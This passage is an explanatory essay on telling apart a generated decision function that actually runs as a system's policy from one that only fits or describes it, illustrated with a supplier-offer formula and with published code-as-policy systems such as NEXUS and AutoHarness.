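# Whether a Generated Decision Function Is the Policy or Only an Account of It

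## What a generated decision function is and what it can be faithful to

A decision function is an explicit rule, formula, tree or program that turns inputs, or values computed from them, into a choice. Lenders' scorecards and hospital triage charts are examples. A person, a search procedure or a language model can produce a decision function, and whatever produces it is its generator. Much of the appeal is that people can read the result. Given a formula with two weights and a threshold, a person can work out the choice on paper. How well a person can do this is the function's simulatability.

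A system's policy is the mapping from observations to actions that the system actually uses when it runs. A generated decision function may be that policy, one step of it, or only an account of a policy that is elsewhere, usually in a neural network. Reading the function is not enough to tell which of these roles it plays.

The generator and the policy can also be separate. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent (a language model that writes and tests software on its own) the source code of various games and control tasks, and the agent wrote programs to play them. When the researchers scored those programs, each one chose its actions without calling the language model again, so the language model was the generator and the program was the policy.

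### A rule for accepting offers

Suppose a company buys parts and has to accept or refuse each supplier's offer. It scores the price between 0 and 1, with 1 for €100 or less and 0 for €200 or more. It scores delivery in the same way, with 1 for the same day and 0 for ten days or longer. It accepts an offer when

0.6 × price value + 0.4 × delivery value ≥ 0.5

An offer at €130 with delivery in six days has a price value of 0.7 and a delivery value of 0.4. The sum is 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, and the company accepts. An offer at €160 with delivery in four days has values of 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and the company refuses.

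The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a decision function switches from one choice to another. Here it is the straight line on which the weighted sum equals exactly 0.5. The weights set the trade-off along this line, where delivery a day and a half sooner offsets an extra €10 in price. The refused offer lies just short of the line, and delivery in three days instead of four would have put it past the line by raising its sum to 0.52.

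The formula takes scores, so something else has to turn an offer such as "€130, six days" into 0.7 and 0.4. That step is also part of the policy.

### The same formula in three systems

The coded buyer is a purchasing program that contains the formula as a line of code. The program computes the sum, compares it with 0.5, and places the order or not depending on the result. The formula is therefore an executed function, meaning that its output is the choice the system makes. If a programmer raises the threshold to 0.6, the program will refuse the €130 offer the next time it comes in.

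The network buyer runs on a neural network that the company trained on its past purchases. An analyst logged thousands of the network's choices and found that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with a threshold of 0.5 reproduced them best. In this case the formula is a surrogate, which is a decision function fitted to imitate a network that still makes the decisions. If the analyst raised the threshold to 0.6 or deleted the file, the network would still buy the same things.

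The chat buyer is a language model that reads each offer as text and replies "accept" or "refuse". When asked how it decides, it answers that it weights price at 0.6 and delivery at 0.4, and accepts offers that score at least 0.5. This is a self-report, a model's own statement of the rule or weights by which it decides. The model may well compute something like this, or it may have produced the sort of sentence people tend to write about purchasing, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

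So the same line of text determines the coded buyer's purchases, approximates the network buyer's, and is a claim about the chat buyer's that nobody has yet checked. Its role can also change while the text stays the same. If the company switched off its network and ran the analyst's formula instead, the formula would stop being a surrogate and become the executed function. It would be an extracted function in both roles, because that term covers any function derived from a trained network, whether it describes the network or replaces it. Some systems generate a new function for each input and use it for that input only, so the weight on price might be 0.6 for one offer and 0.3 for the next.

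### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Fidelity is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, in which a function and the policy it describes give the same decision. If the analyst's formula and the network agree on 960 of 1,000 offers from last year's order book, the fidelity is 0.96 for offers of that kind. Faithfulness is how accurately an account reflects the process that produces the decisions. Plausibility is how convincing people find the account, whether or not it is faithful.

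The literature uses these words more loosely. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found papers giving one name to different quantities and different names to the same quantity. They treat faithfulness and fidelity as a single property. For an explanation that outputs a choice of its own, they measure this property by how much its outputs differ from the model's, and they remark that this is just a comparison of two functions. That is a fair description of fidelity, but faithfulness needs a separate word because two functions can agree on every choice and still reach those choices in different ways.

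Faithfulness and plausibility are easier to tell apart in principle than in practice, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers keep conflating them. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that writes an explanation of each decision and was trained on explanations written by people. This training rewards text that a person might offer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached its decision. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences depend on it.

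Checking whether an account helps people does not show whether it is faithful, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. A system highlights words as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, and their own results improve, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system decided. Ratings by human judges are no better a test, because anyone who could see that an account matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the account.

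The chat buyer's answer would score very high on plausibility, but that is not evidence that the model decides the way the answer describes. The answer's weights are round numbers that add up to one, and it puts price ahead of delivery, as many purchasing managers would.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will diverge from that reasoning for some inputs. A critic who looks for such an input will find one, so readers learn rather little from yet another paper that shows a method to be unfaithful by counterexample. The better question is how faithful an account is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space.

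This suits the network buyer. The formula gives a €20 part the same price value as a €100 part, whereas the network may have learned from past purchases that absurdly cheap parts are usually fakes. The analyst could then trust the formula for ordinary offers and distrust it for suspiciously cheap ones, which is more useful to know than that the formula is "unfaithful". It is hard to say how much faithfulness is enough, and by what measure. Jacovi and Goldberg left that as an open problem, and it seems to have stayed open. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes researchers as still assessing faithfulness through proxies, because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly. In experiments on models' written step-by-step reasoning, Sun found that training a model to score better on one proxy did not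 consistently raise its scores on others, probably because the proxies measure different things.

### When the function is itself the policy

With the coded buyer, there is no such gap to measure. Subhash and colleagues write E(f) for the explanation of a model f, meaning the information that passes from the model to the user, and they set E(f) = f for a model that people can read directly. Fidelity is then 1 on any distribution, because the function is being compared with itself. This score is correct but uninformative, since there is no second decision process for the formula to match.

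We need to check instead whether the system actually runs the formula, and whether it runs anything else. Replying to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who prefers models that are readable by design to explanations of opaque ones, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention, the weights by which many language models combine information from different words. Some researchers had treated these weights as readable reasons for a model's output, until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

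A function can also run exactly as written and still mislead the people who read it. A companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), redefines faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causes, then argues that this accuracy is not enough. Its main example is a text classifier with two stages: a selector picks out some words, and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. The predictor's input is therefore known. But the selector might determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by picking words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for the other. The selected words would still be the predictor's true input, but they would not explain why the text received its label.

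To see whether the patterns carried such information, they had another network predict the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a set of film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it reached 69% for one version of the classifier and 54% for another. They accept that this doesn't prove the predictor used the signal, but it does show that nothing in the design rules it out.

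The coded buyer could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a separate routine computes the "delivery value" from the supplier's country, because someone once found that country predicted delivery time fairly well. The formula still runs, and the weight is still 0.4, but a reader who concludes from the variable's name that the company rewards fast delivery has misunderstood the policy.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

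The difference between the coded buyer and the network buyer is an instance of the distinction between rules that fit behavior and rules that guide it, which the American philosopher W. V. Quine drew in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagines two grammars of English that pick out exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, since guiding "is a matter of cause and effect". Native speakers also fit both grammars, but in Quine's view neither grammar guides them, just as a falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies without being guided by it.

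Quine added that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. This requirement makes sense for schoolboys, but for machines it seems better to drop it and require only that the rule cause the behavior. The formula guides the coded buyer because the computer executes it. The formula fits the network buyer's behavior to the extent that it is faithful, but does not guide the buyer. The chat buyer can state the rule but may not be using it.

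Watching a system for a long time does not necessarily reveal which rule guides it. Suppose the network buyer has dealt with six offers, and the analyst compares the weighted formula with a cruder rule that ignores delivery and accepts whenever the price value is at least 0.5.

| Price value | Delivery value | Weighted sum | Weighted formula | Price-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | accept | accept |
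| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | accept | accept |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | accept | accept |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | refuse | refuse |

If the network made these six choices, both rules fit them perfectly, and the record is no evidence that the network uses delivery time. A new offer of €160 with next-day delivery could distinguish the rules, because its weighted sum is 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60, so the weighted formula accepts it and the price-only rule refuses it. If both values move in steps of 0.1, there are 121 possible pairs of values, and the two rules agree on 101 of them. The fidelity of one rule to the other is 100% on the six recorded offers and 83% on all the possible ones, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution of offers it was measured on.

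Further observation can help distinguish that pair of rules, but not every pair. Consider a rule that adds up shortfalls and refuses when 0.6 × (1 − price value) + 0.4 × (1 − delivery value) is greater than 0.5. Simple algebra shows that it makes the same choice as the weighted formula on every possible offer. So does a table with no weights, just 121 entries marked "accept" or "refuse". Quine calls such rules extensionally equivalent, and it is impossible to tell from a record of choices, however long, which of them is being used.

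Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption they report without defending. It is reasonably safe to infer different reasoning from different predictions. An account that chooses differently from the network cannot exactly describe how the network chooses, so low fidelity counts against faithfulness. But the table and the formula give the same predictions and compute them differently, so even perfect fidelity does not establish faithfulness.

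Quine was arguing with Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar even where another would generate the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it, since judgements about which sentences are well formed could not. He considered asking the speakers but thought this circular, because linguists would be asking a question they had no test for themselves. Asking the chat buyer is not quite as hopeless, because "does price have a weight of 0.6?" has a reasonably clear meaning for anyone who can examine the computation. But the reply is itself behaviour that needs explaining, like the rest. Most philosophers think Chomsky met the challenge, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not.

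For neural networks, one answer is to open the system and change something, which was hardly possible with speakers in 1970. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes this approach from the philosopher Martin Davies. If a single internal component handles all cases of a kind, altering it should change all of those cases together, whereas if the system has memorised its cases one by one, altering one leaves the others unchanged. The weighted formula and the 121-entry table differ in this way. Lowering the price weight in the formula from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the decision on eleven of the 121 possible offers from acceptance to refusal, while editing one entry in the table changes the decision on only one offer. Budding cites experiments in which researchers edited a fact stored in a language model and found that the model's answers to paraphrased prompts also changed, which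 suggests a shared component.

Interventions may still fail to single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations and test each one. Several incompatible algorithms scored perfectly on the standard intervention test for the same network, and a single algorithm could match several different parts of the network equally well. Nobody can search a large network this exhaustively, so it is hard to say how common the problem is there.

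Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, and suggest that for some purposes it may be enough that it predicts the system or lets people control it. With the network buyer, this depends on what the supplier needs the explanation for. A supplier who wants to forecast next month's orders can use any formula that fits, but one who disputes a refusal on the ground that the network gave delivery too much weight has to show that the network weighs delivery at all.

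## Tracing which component chooses the action

A supplier who wants to dispute a refusal first has to find out which part of the system refused the offer. A tester can find this out directly by following one decision from the raw input to the action and listing every component that could have changed it. The tester can then check the list by editing the function and by disconnecting its generator.

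### Following one decision

Suppose a supplier emails the company that runs the coded buyer, offering a part for €130 with delivery "in a week or so". The offer might go through these steps:

1. A language model reads the email and records a price of €130 and a delivery time of seven days.
2. A scoring routine turns these into a price value of 0.7 and a delivery value of 0.3. If an email gives no delivery time, the routine enters 0.5.
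3. The formula computes 0.54, compares it with 0.5 and outputs "accept".
4. If the sum is within 0.02 of the threshold, the program ignores the formula's output and asks a language model to decide.
5. A budget check blocks the order if the department has spent its allowance.
6. An ordering program sends the order.

The formula makes the choice for most offers, but five other components can change what the company buys. If the language model in the first step had read "a week or so" as nine days, the delivery value would have been 0.1 and the sum 0.46, and the company would have refused the offer. The supplier's complaint would then be about how the model read the email, which studying the formula's weights would not reveal.

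Other components can also shape the action after the function has produced its output. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs for humanoid robots. At every timestep the program reads positions and speeds and outputs ten numbers: three for walking and turning, three for the target position of each hand, and one for body height. The program therefore determines where the robot stands and reaches, but a neural network, which the researchers left unchanged, turns the ten numbers into the joint movements that get it there. One program written in simulation succeeded in only 20% of trials on a physical robot until the researchers had the language model revise it.

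These programs can also store information between timesteps, such as whether the robot is approaching a button, lining up with it or pressing it. The same observation can then lead to different commands, so a trace has to record the stored information along with the observation.

Fallbacks are easy to miss because they are often inside commands that look simple. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve AI models write programs that control robots. On its mobile robot, one command chooses how to grasp an object. According to *MobiAgent* (2026), which compares a different robot system with this one, the command runs a neural network that proposes grasps from depth-camera data. If the network proposes none, the command uses simple rules, such as reaching straight down. The program's text is the same in both cases, so only a log can show which component picked the grasp.

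Another command in the same framework sends images and a question to a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), and the program can branch on the answer. Fu and colleagues give the example "which of these segmentation masks should I pick?", where each mask outlines one object in the image. The model chooses the object in this case, even though the choice appears in the program as an ordinary "if".

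### The edit test

In the edit test, the tester changes part of the function, such as a threshold, and checks whether the system's actions change accordingly. The tester should work out beforehand which decisions ought to change, since almost any result looks reasonable afterwards.

One test is to raise the coded buyer's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If both values move in steps of 0.1, 18 of the 121 possible offers have sums of at least 0.5 but less than 0.6. These 18 should change from acceptance to refusal, and the other 103 should stay unchanged. Running all 121 offers through the system before and after the edit shows whether they do. If any component behaves randomly, as language models often do, also running the unedited system twice shows how many decisions vary without any edit.

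If exactly those 18 decisions change, the formula controls the choice for the offers tested. If only 13 change, the other five are worth investigating. They may all involve suppliers with a long-term contract, whose offers another rule accepts automatically.

If editing the formula changes nothing, the formula may be only a description, as it is for the network buyer. But the tester may also have edited a copy that the system never loads, or picked offers that the edit could not affect. Even in a system that runs the formula, changing the threshold to 0.6 would turn only one of the six offers on the network buyer's record from acceptance to refusal, and changing it to 0.55 would turn none.

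A fallback can hide the change too. Suppose the company sends every refused offer to a language model for review, and the model accepts any that look reasonable. After the edit, the formula refuses 18 more offers, the model accepts all 18, and the company buys the same things as before. A tester who looked only at purchases would wrongly conclude that the formula was not in use. Logging the formula's output next to the final action, or repeating the test with the language model switched off, would reveal the mistake.

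In tests on robots and games, each action affects what the system observes next. A robot that turns left instead of right sees a different room, so its later actions may differ whether or not a second component is involved. It is safer to replay each decision separately, from the same recorded situation and with the same memory.

A perfect result on the edit test shows that the function is part of the cause, but it doesn't show that the inputs mean what their names suggest. If a routine computed the delivery value from the supplier's country, as in the earlier example, moving the threshold would still change decisions just as the formula predicts, because the formula runs on whatever values it receives.

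### The removal test

The removal test checks whether the system still decides with the generator disconnected. The tester blocks the connection to the model or withdraws the access key, clears any stored answers, and runs the system on the same inputs as before. The run should be long enough to reach the rare branches, where a call to the model is most likely to have gone unnoticed. The tester then compares the actions from the two runs, since the system may still act but choose differently.

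Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, used generated code in three ways that this test would separate. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, write code for text-based games:

- As a filter, the code proposes legal moves and the model ranks them.
- As a verifier, the code checks a move that the model has proposed, and asks for another if the move is illegal.
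- As a policy, the code picks the move by itself, using only ordinary Python and standard libraries.

Without the model, the filter would list moves with nothing to rank them, and the verifier would have no move to check, but the policy would play as before.

On 16 one-player games, the average reward was 0.673 for the model alone, 0.745 for the model with a verifier, and 0.870 for the code alone. The verifier improved the results without picking any moves. Reading the verifier's code would show which moves are legal, but not why the model preferred one legal move to another.

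A program can also depend on its generator in only one line. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early demonstration of robot programs written by a language model, includes a program that keeps moving the leftmost block to the right as long as that block is the red one. To find "the left most block", the program calls the language model again, which writes more code. Another program in the paper moves the robot sideways until a detector finds an apple, without calling the model. If someone disconnected the language model after it had written both programs, the apple program would still run, but the block program would fail at its first line.

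If a system decides the same way without the generator, the generator takes no part in the decisions tested, but that doesn't show that the function makes them. The network buyer, for instance, would keep buying without the analyst's fitting software. In the chat buyer, the same model states the rule and makes the decisions, so disconnecting it stops every decision and reveals nothing about the rule.

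Fallbacks can also mislead testers. If someone disconnected the grasping network in the robot described above, the robot would still grasp objects using the simpler rules. A tester who checked only whether it grasped objects would conclude that the network had done nothing.

The test also cannot detect what the generator has already put into the function. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read one player's program and write the other player's program in response. An ordinary interpreter runs the response, which does not read the opponent's code and would keep running without the model. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the response still depends on the opponent's code, because the model used that code to write it. If the opponent switches to a new program, the response stays the same until someone runs the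 model again.

### Six arrangements

Together the two tests distinguish most of the ways in which a system can use a generated function.

| Arrangement | What chooses the action | If you edit the function | If you disconnect the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once and run alone | The function | Actions change as predicted | Same decisions |
| Extracted from a network and put in its place | The function | Actions change as predicted | Same decisions, without the network |
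| Fitted to a network that still decides | The network | No change | Same decisions without the fitting software, none without the network |
| Generated per case | The function for that case | Only that case changes | No decisions on new cases |
| Stated by the model | The model | No change, unless the model reads the edited text | No decisions |
| Mixed | Functions and networks together | Some actions change, or only the options | Depends on which steps call the generator |

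The first two rows have the same results because they differ only in where the function came from. The coded buyer belongs in the first row if someone types in the price and delivery time, but in the last row if a language model reads the emails and decides the close cases. For a mixed system, it helps to ask which decisions the readable part makes.

### NEXUS, a mixed system in three variants

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a game-playing system with two levels. The lower level is a set of skills, each a neural network that picks moves and was trained on its own reward. The upper level picks which skill to use at each step. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, the skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for oxygen. The researchers built the upper level in three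 ways.

In the neural variant, a network scores each skill and the system uses the highest-scoring one. A person can see which skill is active, but no readable code determines any choice during play. The rewards for the skills are readable code, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers revised, but they were used only in training. Editing one afterwards would not change how the system plays, so the rewards are not the policy, though a reader might mistake them for it.

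The symbolic variant replaces that network with rules. GPT-4o drafted them from the game's manual, and the researchers then changed the order of priority and adjusted the thresholds, for instance lowering the cutoff for low oxygen from 20 to 10. The submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is within 40 pixels. If none is, it rescues a diver if one is available and fights if not. These rules choose every skill, but they don't control how the submarine moves. Once they have chosen surfacing, a network steers the submarine.

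In the neuro-symbolic variant, rules filter the skills and a network selects among those that remain. The rules always permit fighting. They permit rescuing when a diver is available, and surfacing when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. When oxygen is at 8, a diver is available and an enemy is close, the symbolic rules pick surfacing, whereas the neuro-symbolic rules permit all three skills and leave the choice entirely to the network. When there is plenty of oxygen and no divers are around, the neuro-symbolic rules permit only fighting, so they determine the choice.

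We can estimate how often the readable rules leave the network a choice of skill. In Seaquest, the rescue skill was active in about 20% of all steps and 30% of the steps in which the rules permitted it, so they permitted it in about 67% of steps. Surfacing was active in 7% of all steps and 70% of the permitted ones, so it was permitted in about 10%. Since the rules always permit fighting as well, the network had a real choice in between 67% and 77% of steps. The rules alone determined the skill in only about a quarter to a third of steps.

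An edit test would give a different result in each variant. Suppose someone raises the low-oxygen threshold from 10 back to 20. With oxygen at 15 and divers left to rescue, the symbolic variant will surface where it used to fight or rescue. In the neuro-symbolic variant, the edit only adds surfacing to the permitted skills, and the network may well choose another skill, as it did in 30% of the steps where surfacing was permitted. The neural variant has no threshold to edit. Disconnecting GPT-4o would not affect any of the variants, because it is used only before play begins.

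Emunds and colleagues ran a kind of removal test on the selecting network by replacing its choice with a random one wherever the rules permitted more than one skill. Scores fell in Seaquest and, less sharply, in Kangaroo, another Atari game, so the network's choices matter. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because each random choice lasted at least 20 steps, while the network could switch skills at every step. Some of the loss may come from that delay.

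In the normal version of Seaquest, the neural, symbolic and neuro-symbolic variants averaged about 2,100, 2,230 and 2,190 points, too close to tell which variant was playing. When the researchers removed the enemies, the averages were 0, 9,400 and 2,500, and scores for the two variants that use rules varied widely between training runs.

Comparisons of rule length also depend on what the rules decide. NEXUS's symbolic rules for Seaquest need three checks per decision on average, against nearly 24 for an earlier system, NUDGE. But NUDGE's rules pick each move, while NEXUS's pick only a skill and leave the moves to networks, which accounts for at least part of the difference. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the rules.

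### Readable programs with opaque inputs

In the main NEXUS experiments, Emunds and colleagues gave the system the positions of divers and enemies directly. A version that worked from the screen image would need an object detector, and "an enemy is within 40 pixels" would then mean that the detector had placed an enemy within that distance. To imitate an unreliable detector, they made 10% of detections fail during play and added random errors to the positions. In Seaquest, every system they tested lost a significant part of its score, although the rules had not changed. In Kangaroo, to their surprise, scores went up.

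This problem is easier to see in robot programs, because the program can be completely readable and run exactly as written. The apple program from *Code as Policies* has two lines, which keep the robot moving right until the detector finds an apple. It passes both tests. Doubling the speed in the second line makes the robot move twice as fast, and replacing "apple" with "orange" makes it continue past the apple. The program still runs when the language model that wrote it is switched off.

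Why the robot stopped at one spot rather than another, however, depends on how the detector turns camera images into a yes or a no. Liang and colleagues used two ready-made neural networks, MDETR and ViLD, as detectors in their experiments. If the detector took a red ball for an apple, the robot would stop at the ball even though the program had run correctly. In another of their examples, a person asks the robot why it stopped, and the language model writes a line of code that makes the robot say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." That describes the program accurately, but the detector may have been wrong about the banana.

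Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, see this as a general weakness of such programs, which they say use whatever the perception modules return without checking it, so errors build up. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Gao and colleagues somewhat overstate the lack of checks, since Fu and colleagues found programs that compared objects' heights to confirm that one was on top of another. But when those heights also come from perception modules, such a check is better at detecting that a block has fallen than that a detector has made an error.

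One way to test how much the inputs contribute is to replace them with correct ones. Fu and colleagues did this in simulation by having models write programs with the same high-level commands in two settings. The simulator supplied true positions and outlines in one setting, and perception modules estimated them from camera images in the other. The average success rate was higher with the true values.

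The company could do much the same with the coded buyer. Someone would read a few hundred emails and enter the prices and delivery times by hand, and the formula would then run once on those values and once on the language model's values. Wherever the two runs produce different decisions, the language model's reading of the email determined the outcome.

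## What to check when the function itself runs

Once a tester has confirmed that the formula makes the coded buyer's choices, they don't need to measure the formula's fidelity. The same is true of a much longer program, as long as "the function" includes everything the program uses to choose: its stored data, its memory of earlier steps and the routines it calls.

Even a reader who understands the inputs can misunderstand the function, because it may be too complicated to follow and the comments and summaries that most people read instead may be inaccurate. Both risks are small with one line of arithmetic, but language models now write control programs hundreds of lines long.

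### Control programs by GPT-6 Astra

In their November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-6 Astra to write programs. In 16 tasks, Codex could practise for up to 1,600 episodes per task, testing and revising its program. In the other tasks, it could not practise but usually had recordings of earlier attempts. Its instructions ruled out training neural networks. The finished programs ran without GPT-6 Astra and received the same observations as the competing methods.

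On 15 of the 16 tasks that allowed practice, the programs beat model-free reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error without predicting its environment. In one StarCraft battle, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots, Codex's programs won 100% of games and the trained networks won 6%. The exception was a battle of eight Marines against nine, where the programs won 85% of games and the networks won 95%. The programs' win rates are slightly inflated because they come from the validation games used to select the final programs, but this can't explain a gap of 94 points.

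The programs did less well at walking and running. DreamerV3, a method that does learn to predict its environment, outscored them on both tasks with a two-legged walking robot. On nine other locomotion tasks, where Codex had recordings but no practice, its programs averaged 59.9 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, compared with 80.6 for the best competing method. On three maze tasks, again with recordings but no practice, they averaged 176.9, compared with 62.0 for the best competitor.

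Parts of these programs are easy to read. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range, so a Stalker benefits from backing away between shots. In the program for the first battle, a Stalker retreats if the nearest visible enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units. For three steps after a recorded attack, this distance rises to 5.7 units. If that Zealot is 4 units away, a Stalker will retreat if its last recorded attack was two steps ago. If the attack was six steps ago, the Stalker will shoot, provided it has a target in range.

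The whole program is about 200 lines long, and some of those lines never run in this battle. The program uses the length of the observation to identify other StarCraft battles and has separate rules for them, including a retreat rule for Marines, though this battle has no Marines. A reader could easily mistake that rule for part of the policy, but a coverage tool, which records the lines a program executes, would show that the rule never runs here.

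Zhang and colleagues describe the programs as interpretable decision rules rather than opaque mappings from situations to actions. That fits the retreat rule much better than it fits one of their controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. From ten recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, Codex built this controller with kernel ridge regression, which computes each joint command as a weighted sum over stored examples:

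command(s) = α₁k(s, s₁) + α₂k(s, s₂) + … + αₙk(s, sₙ)

Here s is the robot's current state, s₁ to sₙ are recorded states, and k measures how similar two states are. The fitting procedure chooses the weights α to bring the sum close to the recorded commands while penalizing large weights. The controller scored 41.0, about the same as the recordings it learned from.

The formula fits on one line, and the controller runs it exactly as written. But the recordings contain 10,000 states of 17 numbers each, and the controller has to produce six commands at every step. Unlike the retreat rule, it has no threshold a person could point to. If someone asked why the robot had pushed off with its back leg, the best answer would be that it had done something similar in similar recorded states. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, one of Codex's controllers used 48,000 reference states.

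Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) note in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* that coding agents can write programs containing neural networks, and they excluded such programs from their study to keep the results readable. The remaining controllers, which steer simulated flows of liquid or gas, matched or beat the best deep reinforcement learning policy in 10 of 13 environments. So readable programs can compete, but researchers who want them have to ask for readability as well as code.

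### A rock-paper-scissors program with 32 predictors

Google DeepMind's *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about readability, describing the policies its method produces as "fully interpretable, represented by commented source code."

The method builds a pool of programs for a two-player game. In each of 20 rounds, it plays the programs against one another and finds an equilibrium mix, which assigns each program a probability such that no program in the pool can expect to beat the mix. It then prompts a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a new program that does well against this mix, and adds the result to the pool. In one variant, linear refinement, the model may rewrite a losing program up to ten times. An older version trains a neural network in each round instead of prompting for a program.

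One test game was rock-paper-scissors, played in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs that people had written for international competitions. Hennes and colleagues measured the average result against all 43 and the loss to the most damaging one, then subtracted the second figure from the first to get a combined score.

| Player | Average result | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
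| Programs with linear refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Language model asked at every throw (27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Language model asked at every throw (70 billion parameters, from earlier work) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Neural networks from the older method | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The two language-model players read the moves so far, predict the opponent's next move and play whatever beats it, which takes 1,000 model calls per match. Writing the pool of 20 programs takes at most 220 calls, since each program needs one draft and no more than ten rewrites. The programs can then play any number of matches without calling the model. The programs scored about as well as the smaller language model and clearly worse than the larger one.

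In the other game, a simplified form of poker, the best variant of the method averaged 49.3 against three opponents. A strategy computed to be nearly unbeatable averaged 39.8, because it exploits weak opponents less. The programs lost only 4.4 to that strategy.

The best single rock-paper-scissors program averaged 238.3, which would have put it between second and third place in the competition. It consists of 32 predictors that vote on the opponent's next move. Some assume that the opponent repeats a pattern, others that the opponent is reacting to the program's own moves. Each predictor's score starts at 1. After every throw, the program multiplies the score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the predictor was right. It weights each predictor's next vote by the fifth power of its score, then plays the move that beats the one with the most weight.

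A predictor that is always right approaches a score of 1/(1 − 0.985), or about 66.7. One that is right a third of the time, as guessing would be, settles around 22.2. The first score is three times the second, and raising the scores to the fifth power makes the perfect predictor's vote count 3⁵ = 243 times as much as a guesser's. One perfect predictor therefore outvotes 31 guessers, and a person could easily predict the program's moves against an opponent who always plays rock.

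Against a subtler opponent, the best predictor might be right 60% of the time and several others 50%. Its vote would then count only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as much as each of theirs, so three of them could outvote it if they agreed. To predict the next throw by hand, a person would have to update 21 tables of counts, look up 32 predictions, and add up 32 fifth powers. The program also breaks ties at random, so nobody can predict those throws by reading the code.

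This only partly supports the description "fully interpretable". Hennes and colleagues set out to test whether their programs are demonstrably more interpretable than neural networks, but their evidence is their own reading of the best programs. They did not ask other people to predict a program's moves, or measure readability in some other way. The programs do have an advantage over a network, since every operation has a stated form, and someone with a log of the match and the random numbers could reconstruct any past throw. That makes them fully inspectable, but it doesn't mean that a person can follow them while they play.

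A program from Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, is much easier to follow. It assigns jobs to machines in a factory by choosing among three standard scheduling rules. Five measures describe the factory's current state: machine load balance (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations available (AO), the balance of remaining job times (JD), and the balance of the shortest remaining operation times (ST). The program is:

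- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, put the job with the most work remaining first.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, put the job with the fewest operations remaining first.
- Otherwise, put the shortest operation first.

If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so it picks the job with the fewest operations left. Anyone with a calculator can work this out in a minute or two, but explaining to a factory manager what the 1.84 means is harder, because it depends on how the program computes each "balance".

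### How to measure readability

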